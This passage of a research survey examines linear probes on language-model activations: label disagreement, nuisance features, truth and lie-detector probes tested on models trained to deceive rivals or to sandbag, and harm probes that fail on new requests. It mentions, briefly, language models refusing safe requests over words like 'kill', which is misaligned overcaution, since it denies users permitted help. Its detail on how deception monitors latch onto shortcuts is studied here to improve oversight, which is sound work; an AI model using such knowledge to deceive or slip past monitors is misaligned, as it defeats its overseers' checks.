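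Labels also depend on who the raters are. In the DICES data, the majority of the crowd disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. A probe trained on the experts' labels would therefore flag far more conversations as unsafe than one trained on the crowd's.

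Differences between demographic groups were smaller. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed slightly more with each other (0.215) than with everyone else (0.189), while age and gender alone made no significant difference. Race and gender together mattered more. White men agreed with each other relatively well and chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed with each other the least (0.07), so treating them as a group with a shared view would be a mistake.

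*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. A person's background therefore helps a little to predict their judgement, but people with similar backgrounds still disagree a great deal.

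### Predicting the spread of opinion

A probe could learn from the votes themselves instead of the majority's verdict. In training, each label changes the probe's weights in proportion to the error, the label minus the current probability p. If 60 of 100 raters call a request harmful, and training uses every vote as a separate label, the errors add up to

60(1 − p) + 40(0 − p) = 100(0.6 − p)

This is the same as using the label 0.6 a hundred times. With no other change to the probe, training then pushes its output for this request toward 0.6, while a majority label would push it toward 1.

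We don't yet know whether activations contain enough information to predict such shares, and the available evidence comes from methods other than probing. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that small models trained on human labels often predicted disagreement better than prompted large models. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that prompting with a few examples often failed to capture the full range of views on hate speech. But *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the distribution of labels from language models partly matched the pattern of human disagreement, though results differed between models. This suggests that models have some information about how divided people are, though it doesn't show that a linear probe could find it.

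An output of 0.5 from such a probe could mean that people are evenly divided, or that the probe has found nothing useful. Comparing outputs with actual votes can distinguish these cases, but the comparison has to include the direction of opinion as well as its spread. If 20% of people call a request harmful and the probe predicts 80%, its prediction matches the spread of opinion but reverses the majority.

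### Distributions or a written policy

The main reason to keep all the votes is that researchers can't recover them later. With the full distribution, they can test a probe separately on clear and disputed cases, or count a request as harmful if even a fifth of people object to it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a family of models that treat disagreement as a consistent difference between annotators instead of noise around one true answer. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of harm ratings.

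But distributions of labels are expensive to collect, and they mix opinions with mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for careless work and still could not fully separate sincere disagreement from error. A distribution also depends on whom the researchers recruited, so they still have to decide whose opinions should count.

A company that runs a filter has to block a request or let it through, and a written policy makes that decision consistent. It also makes errors easier to identify, because a reviewer can compare each label with the rule. For their Hebrew treebank, Zeldes and colleagues turned parts of the annotation guidelines into automatic checks, which each sentence's annotation had to pass before annotators could mark it as final. A safety policy is harder to automate, but it can list examples and exceptions. Somebody has to choose the rules, though, and as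 Oesterling and colleagues note, clarifying an ambiguous policy often means taking a side in a dispute about values.

For probes that detect harmful requests, the best approach is probably to write a policy, have several people apply it to each request, and keep all their labels. The policy defines what the probe should detect, and the remaining disagreement shows where the policy is unclear or where annotators make mistakes.

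The same approach would help much less with deception, where the facts that matter are hidden. If 60 of 100 people think a model's answer was meant to mislead, that 60% measures how the answer looks to readers. A probe trained on those votes might learn to predict which answers seem deceptive to people, and it would then miss lies that people find convincing.

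## When two concepts fit the same labels

If only the harmful requests in a training set mention poison, a probe may learn to detect mentions of poison even though every label is correct. Adding requests that break the pattern, such as harmless ones that mention poison, helps, but a probe can rank all of them correctly and still partly measure whether a request mentions poison.

### Two scores with a perfect AUROC

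Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if the target is present and 0 if it is absent, and let N be the same for the nuisance attribute. One probe's score is T. Another's is T + αN, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, four requests get these scores:

| Request | T (harmful) | N (mentions poison) | First score: T | Second score: T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
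| How to poison a neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| How to burgle a neighbour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| How to store rat poison safely | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| How to store paint safely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every harmful request above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1, however many requests of each kind the test contains. With a threshold of 0.8, both classify every request correctly. But if somebody changes "rat poison" to "paint" in the third request, the first score stays at 0 while the second falls from 0.6 to 0.

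The difference causes errors when new data goes beyond these four combinations. Suppose N can exceed 1 for texts that mention poison repeatedly, and a safety leaflet has N = 2. Its second score is 1.2, higher than the score for the burglary request.

### Edits that change only the nuisance attribute

To measure how much real probes depend on a nuisance attribute, Klein used texts edited so that only that attribute changed. The study covered two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance attributes. For restaurant reviews, people had rewritten what a review said about the food without changing its opinion of the service. A language model made the other edits. It swapped the pronouns and first names in biographies of surgeons and nurses and reworded product reviews, such as by changing "doesn't work" to "fails" or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".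 Two language models checked the edits, and Klein kept only those both accepted.

Klein measures sensitivity as the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips the nuisance attribute, divided by the average difference in score between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 0 means the edit has no net effect, and 1 means it moves the score as much as changing the target class would. The second score in the table above has a sensitivity of 0.6.

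In the training data, the nuisance attribute matched the target in 90% of examples. Klein trained 70 standard probes for each pair and model, using different layers, training methods and settings, then compared the ones whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best:

| Target | Nuisance attribute | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity in Qwen | Sensitivity in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
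| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Rewriting the comments about food moved the score of one of the best service probes 83% of the way from one class to the other. Of two equally accurate probes for telling surgeons from nurses, one could be more than four times as sensitive to gender as the other. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC doesn't solve this. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so a higher AUROC went with lower sensitivity in some settings and higher sensitivity in others.

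Negative product reviews naturally contain more negation than positive ones, but they use the first person about as often. When Klein selected training reviews so that both attributes matched the target equally often, the probes became at least as sensitive to the first person as to negation. The correlation in the training data was enough to make a probe depend on an attribute ordinarily unrelated to the target.

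Klein then trained probes on decorrelated data, in which the nuisance attribute was equally common in both target classes. Most of the systematic effect disappeared. For gender, negation and the first person, the most accurate probes had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero. For restaurant reviews, sensitivity in Qwen still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. One reason is that the directions for food and service lie close together in the activations, so a probe that follows one partly follows the other. Increases and decreases also cancel out in the averages. In a typical service probe, an edit about food moved the score up or down by 0.25, but the net shift was only 0.07.

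If decorrelated training data isn't available, researchers can choose among probes by how well they rank examples where target and nuisance disagree. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen, this lowered the chosen probe's sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13. Sensitivity fell to 0.03 when the candidates included probes that Klein had trained after erasing gender information from the activations, and the AUROC dropped by only 0.002.

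These remedies require labels for the nuisance attribute, so somebody has to think of it first. A probe that passes the test for gender may still depend on the names of hospitals. A further experiment on online comments shows this risk. Klein correlated toxicity with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people, and the most accurate toxicity probes usually scored harmless comments about these groups higher than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

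### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

In Klein's correlated training data, one example in ten broke the pattern. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a case in which none do. In this experiment, a system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for instance by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

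| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning that a particular letter means 1.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, using the secret bit as the label, and calls it a truth probe. A colleague trains one on the same trials with the prescribed answer as the label. The two lists of labels are identical, so training produces the same weights both times. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show whether it detects truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing".

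On rival trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer always have opposite values. Let A be the probe's AUROC for the secret bit, which is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0, counting a tie as half. Using the prescribed answer as the label swaps the two groups, so the AUROC becomes 1 − A. The two AUROCs add up to 1 because of how the trials are labelled, whatever the model or probe.

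Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. On those trials, a last-layer probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit over three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, it scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the truth was still decodable. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, as the name "truth probe" might suggest.

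This reversal is possible with these labels, but not inevitable. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Even in the Gemma model, the ally probe ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers and reversed only in the later ones, closer to the output. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B without any reward training, one trained under a different system prompt and another under the prompt in use. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

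The secret bit is written in the prompt, so the probe from mixed trials may only be reading a copy that the model carried forward to the last layer. That probe also had about 700 training examples, roughly half of them rival trials labelled with the truth, while the ally probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare probes with equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. A company monitoring a model it has never caught lying would also have no labelled lies to add to the training data.

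Jayabahu addressed the first limit with prompts in which the model has to work out the bit. One prompt gives the number of items in each of two queues and defines the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. For an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on mixed trials was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not just detecting a copied word. However, this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to use rewards to train models to play this version failed.

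It is also unclear whether the model uses the decoded bit. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the direction obtained from mixed trials, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Being told to lie

The same ambiguity affects a common way of training deception probes. Bajwa and Poesio labelled their examples by whether an instruction had called for honesty or deception. In a game like Jayabahu's, where the model gives its own answers, one can calculate how often that label agrees with whether the model lied. Consider only trials in which obeying the deceptive instruction means lying, half of them with each instruction. If the model lies at rate d_honest under the honest instruction and d_deceptive under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on this share of trials:

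½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under one honest instruction and on 68.8% under the matching deceptive one, so the labels "lied" and "was told to lie" agreed on about 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so its labels always agreed. A fully obedient model is therefore the worst source of training data for separating the two concepts, because it lies exactly when it is told to.

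With a larger set of instructions, Gemma sometimes disobeyed, so Jayabahu could test the two readings against each other. The probes had learned to recognise the deceptive instruction. If they had also learned to detect lying, they should have given higher scores to actual lies among trials that all had such an instruction. Jayabahu trained a separate probe for each wording of the instruction. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for another, so the first probe tended to score lies higher than truthful answers and the second tended to score them lower.

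### Recognising the model instead of the lie

A competing concept can be unrelated to honesty, such as which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. They trained probes to tell deceptive text from honest text, using embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) instead of the suspected model's activations. The probes caught 89% of the deceptive texts in a test that mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

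The probes had learned to recognise which model had written a text. They could also tell one model's honest answers from another's, although neither set contained any deception. Lin and colleagues recommend this comparison as a standard check. Its advantage over Klein's edits is that researchers don't have to guess the nuisance attribute in advance. If a deception probe can separate two sets of honest answers, it must be using something other than deception.

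Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when one model rates another's work for suspicious behaviour. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer tended to look suspicious even if it was an honest mistake. As an alternative, they compared a model's answers to different phrasings of the same question. They reasoned that a model that lacks an ability is confused in a consistent way, whereas one that feigns incompetence has to choose how to appear weak. This method caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false-alarm rate, so some signal of deception remained without the shortcut of treating wrong answers as suspicious.

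### Truth and what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the general problem before these experiments, using the example of an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. But a thief might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. If the AI can predict the video because its internal model of the room includes the tampering, it has information the people need. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such information honestly.

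The obvious method is to add a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe is a simple reporter. People train it on easy cases, where they know what happened, and hope it will also be right in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator translates what the AI represents about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In easy cases, the person is right, so the reporters give the same answers. If the thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

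These cases have the same structure as the secret-bit game, with human belief in place of the prescribed answer. Easy cases correspond to ally trials, and cases of undetectable tampering correspond to rival trials. If the people who label the training data make errors, the human simulator would reproduce them and fit the labels better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues say that even with perfect labels, it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

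Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes track the correct answer or the model's output. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one task, the models learned to accept sums for Bob if the first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output were the same, and tested them on Bob's.

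In middle layers, the probes usually followed the correct answer instead of the output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between an untruthful baseline and a truthful one. When Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions, it recovered 75% of the gap between baselines that averaged 0.53 and 0.87, which is an AUROC of roughly 0.79. In later layers the results became less predictable.

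Mallen and colleagues therefore agree fairly well with Jayabahu. Probes on middle layers often track the truth, and probes on the last layers can track the answer the model is about to give, even though the labels fit both. That is a good reason to probe middle layers, but researchers have seen this pattern only in the models they tested, and a probe could score perfectly on Alice's questions even in a model that doesn't follow it.

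### Probes that need no labels

If human labels might lead a probe to simulate a human, one response is to do without them. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, looks for a property that behaves logically like truth. It takes questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations for each question followed by "Yes" and by "No". It then trains a probe that gives a probability p⁺ to the first version and p⁻ to the second, and makes this quantity as small as possible across all questions:

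[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition fits any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it has an odd number. Both parts of the formula would then be exactly zero, the best possible value, although the probe would only be detecting whether the word count is even. A linear probe may not be able to compute every such property from the activations, but the formula doesn't favour truth over the others it can compute.

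Their experiments suggest that these probes pick up whatever stands out most in the activations. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that don't use labels fell to chance accuracy in classifying the reviews. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

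A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes matched her wrong answers on texts about companies while still classifying other topics well.

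Farquhar and colleagues are careful about what these probes measure. In their experiment with film reviews, the prompt contained Alice's verdict and then a second verdict, so a probe might only detect whether the two words matched. They argue more broadly that representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge is. Stricter consistency tests might rule out "Banana" without ruling out what a typical human believes.

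An ordinary probe trained with labels did well in all these experiments. Alice's stated opinion was random, so it disagreed with the true sentiment in about half of the reviews, and a probe that tracked her opinion would not have fit the labels.

### Filling in the missing combinations

When two explanations fit their data, researchers who study syntax can test sentences for which the explanations predict different results. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, use the example "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". The verb would be "plays" if it agreed with the nearest noun, "donkey", but it is "play" because it agrees with the subject, "dogs". A minimal pair that differs only in the verb form therefore shows which rule a model follows.

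Removing such sentences from training has a measurable effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues filtered sentences that separate the rules out of English text, then trained small language models on the rest. On pairs built to test agreement, these models preferred the correct sentence 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that had seen separating sentences in only the first half of their training reached 61.5%.

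Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built the missing combinations systematically. They paired grammatical features with superficial ones, for instance whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains "the". Simple sentences of this kind would be:

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats who eat the mice are purring | yes | yes | training |
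| Cats who are eating mice purr | no | no | training |
| Cats who eat mice are purring | yes | no | test |
| Cats who are eating the mice purr | no | yes | test |

They trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify the first two kinds of sentence and tested them on the last two. Versions pretrained on little text could learn the grammatical feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels, but they tended to use the superficial feature when both fitted. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words used the grammatical feature with some regularity in that case. So even when a property is decodable, a model can still use an easier one that fits the same labels. Replacing between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with examples like the last two rows could shift a model toward the grammatical feature, and models pretrained on more text needed fewer replacements.

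This works because grammar supplies the right label for every row. For honesty, researchers can fill in the table if they know the truth independently and can name the competing concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for three concepts that often accompany truth in training data. One is compliance with instructions. A prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is true but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is false but in the right ones. In another test, the false answer was more probable than the true one. In the remaining test, the false answer matched the private belief of a character the model was playing.

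Each of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined did badly on at least one test. In the compliance test on Llama-3.3-70B, all but one had an AUROC below 0.4, and the exception ranked every answer the wrong way round in the test with the character's belief. The researchers then trained a new probe on true and false statements, together with questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They labelled all the answers by whether they were true, as Jayabahu did with rival trials. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, which is unsurprising because its training data was designed to separate truth from compliance and probability. It also scored 0.976 on a harder test that placed true and false answers after the same prompt, such as an instruction to play a flat-earther.

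Other competing concepts probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 in the test with characters such as the flat-earther. Something other than the three named concepts must have caused the low score.

A model's false statement is a lie only if the model represents the facts correctly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) reports that existing model organisms often fail this requirement. If training a model to state falsehoods has also changed what it represents as true, its false statements are mistakes, and a lie detector is right not to flag them. Researchers who label those statements as lies would count the detector's correct answers as errors.

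Researchers can therefore fill in the table for simple facts that people can check and that a model reliably gets right when it has no reason to lie. For the diamond, the missing row would need examples of tampering that no person could detect, labelled by people who knew about it. Researchers can stage such examples by hiding evidence from some of the people who judge the video. They can't collect labelled examples of tampering that nobody understands, which is where a human simulator and a direct translator would differ most.

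## Harm: probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones

People disagree about which requests are harmful, partly because harm depends on more than a request's wording. But they can check a label without knowing what a model believes or intends.

### What the label depends on

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text of the request, I is the user's intent, and C is the context, such as the user's role and whether they have permission. The function h can be read as the policy that turns these into a verdict of harmful or harmless. A security analyst and a criminal might both ask how a certain computer virus spreads. A policy that allows defensive work would label the two requests differently, but a probe would give them the same score, because the same text produces the same activations. Schwarz therefore labels only what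 a request asks for, not what the user privately intends.

On this definition, "How to kill a Python process" is an easy case. It asks how to stop a running Python program, which is harmless under nearly any policy, so a probe that flags it is probably reacting to the word "kill". *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones in this way. It reports that several language models refused such requests, and attributes the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words.

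### Accurate on familiar requests, wrong on new ones

The best-known case against harm probes is *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It tested probes on seven models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Its input was the last layer's activation for the last token of the request.

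Each probe learned from one dataset of harmless requests and one of harmful requests. On held-out examples from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. Wang and colleagues then took probes trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and either of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three new datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The table gives the range over the seven models:

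| Harmful training data | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught | Dolly requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% | 4.8% to 11.0% |

In 23 of the 28 tests on new harmful requests, the probes caught fewer than 30%. Probes on larger models did not reliably catch more. In the three models where Wang and colleagues also tried the first and middle layers, probes on those layers caught between 23% and 46% of the AdvBench requests.

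They ran several more experiments to find out what the probes had learned. One compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and harmless training requests. On held-out examples from the training datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to separate harmful from harmless requests in these datasets, so the probes' 98% accuracy is weak evidence that they detect harm. This doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words.

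In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy on these cleaned texts was low. For instance, the probe for Gemma-3-4B was 24.4% accurate on cleaned AdvBench requests, which means it flagged 75.6% of these harmless requests as harmful.

GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned texts without changing their harmless meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared:

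| Model | Source of the texts | Cleaned texts flagged | Flagged after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

The cleaned and reworded texts have the same content, so phrasing must have had a large effect on the probes' scores. The recovery is weaker evidence that the probes could recognise harmless content, because similar probes had already classified most unfamiliar text as harmless, including most of HarmBench when it was new to them. A probe that does this would also score well on the reworded texts. Some of the cleaned texts were also odd, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder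 money".

Finally, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe requests in *XSTest*, including ones like the question about Python. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found a similar but smaller problem. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes learn superficial patterns, and that this is inherent to probing. Three of the models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether requests were harmful, correctly classifying 96.5% to 100% of each dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently compute the distinction, even though the probes had failed to detect it.

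### One source for each class

If every harmless training request comes from Alpaca and every harmful one from BeaverTailsEval, any consistent difference between the two collections, such as length, tone or punctuation, predicts the label. Jayabahu's ally trials had the same problem, because the secret bit and the prescribed answer always matched.

Activations contain information about where a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a linear classifier to tell which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Some datasets are also easier than others. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others.

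Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network, which flagged about as many cleaned texts as the support vector machine did. But all three were trained on the same data, in which the source of a request predicts its label just as well as its harmfulness does. The comparisons therefore can't show whether probing or the data is at fault.

Another limitation is that the probes were scored by their accuracy at a fixed threshold. That accuracy can fall sharply on new data even if the probe still generally ranks dangerous requests above harmless ones.

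The published accuracies only put limits on how well the probes ranked the new requests. With ForbiddenQuestions as training data, the probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly requests and no HarmBench requests. Each flagged Dolly request therefore scored higher than every HarmBench request, so the probe misordered at least 10.2% of the pairs made up of one Dolly request and one HarmBench request. Its AUROC could have been anywhere from 0 to about 0.90. A better threshold could have improved the results, perhaps a great deal, but it could not have made this probe reliable.

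Schwarz measured both ranking and threshold errors in five models. Schwarz trained the probes on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests and set a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On new requests from broad datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.996. On a harder test of 70 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But the original threshold also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests, because they scored far above ordinary ones.

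These probes erred in the opposite direction from those of Wang and colleagues, which missed most new harmful requests. Changing the training method can reverse the error even when the data stays the same. Schwarz's main probes used the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations. Logistic regression and two other classifiers, trained on the same activations, blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

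The main probes also rarely flagged harmless questions like the one about Python. They flagged at most 1.2% of the safe requests in *XSTest*, compared with 40% to 80% in the 2025 study. Probes can therefore avoid false alarms over words that only sound dangerous. But a probe that ignores the word "kill" in a programming question can still fail to distinguish analysing a virus from spreading one.

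Schwarz then trained new probes on the matched pairs for three of the models. They reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. These results are the best evidence against the claim that probes inevitably learn superficial features, but they are not conclusive. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.955 when trained on the same kind of pairs. Language models wrote the pairs and may have left cues in the vocabulary.

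Detecting prompt injection, a related target, gives a cleaner comparison. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added matched harmless texts to the training data while keeping the classifier and layer fixed. False alarms on such texts fell from 57% to 22%.

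The best layer to probe may also depend on how hard the examples are. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that, in two models, probes worked best in early to middle layers when the harmless requests were easy to tell from harmful ones, but in much later layers when they were hard to tell apart. The paper suggests that recognising harm takes more computation than recognising a surface cue.

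The 2025 study is therefore strong evidence that near-perfect accuracy on familiar data doesn't establish that a probe detects harm. It also shows that taking each class of training examples from a single source is a bad way to train such a probe, but it can't show how well probes would do with better data.

### Training on many sources

Fomin trained probes on a collection of datasets, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. The collection included harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety training, prompt injections and ordinary text. For Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary in-distribution test gave an AUROC of 0.996, while testing on the left-out datasets gave 0.912. Wang and colleagues used the same model, so one can roughly compare what the two kinds of training data achieve:

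| Training data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Fomin's other datasets | 42.8% | 90.8% | 99.6% |

The studies used different classifiers, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the probe trained on many sources did better on all three datasets, with a large gain on AdvBench. On HarmBench it missed more than half of the requests. Fomin tried seven standard methods for reducing dependence on particular datasets, and the best of them added only 0.7 percentage points. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests, compared with 69.7% for the probe, and raised fewer false alarms.

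McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had more success with high-stakes conversations, which Bajwa and Poesio also studied. A question about chest pain is high-stakes but not a harmful request. They trained the probes on about 8,000 messages that GPT-4o wrote in four languages, with varied length, tone and style. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations with a chatbot.

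The researchers' best probe design for Llama-3.3-70B averaged an AUROC of 0.916 on the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on data like its training data. It far outperformed a classifier based on word frequencies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.887, compared with 0.774 for Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe for the same model on real conversations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the 70B probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model the researchers tried as a classifier caught 55%, but used far more computation.

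This is good evidence that a probe trained on varied data can rank unfamiliar conversations well, but the test was easier than real use would be. GPT-4o rated the stakes of every conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7. GPT-4o also labelboth the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned the particular way GPT-4o labels stakes. The researchers call the concept of high stakes "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent". In a sample of the test data, two people gave the same yes-or-no label 77.6% of the time, and each agreed with GPT-4o more often (86.7%). Single words could also mislead the probe. It classified a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

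### Expert labels and harmless look-alikes

For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose a single kind of harm, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Security experts labelled requests for attacks and collected legitimate requests that resemble them, such as one to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The training data included these look-alikes along with ordinary traffic and longer conversations. The table compares a linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the request:

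| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
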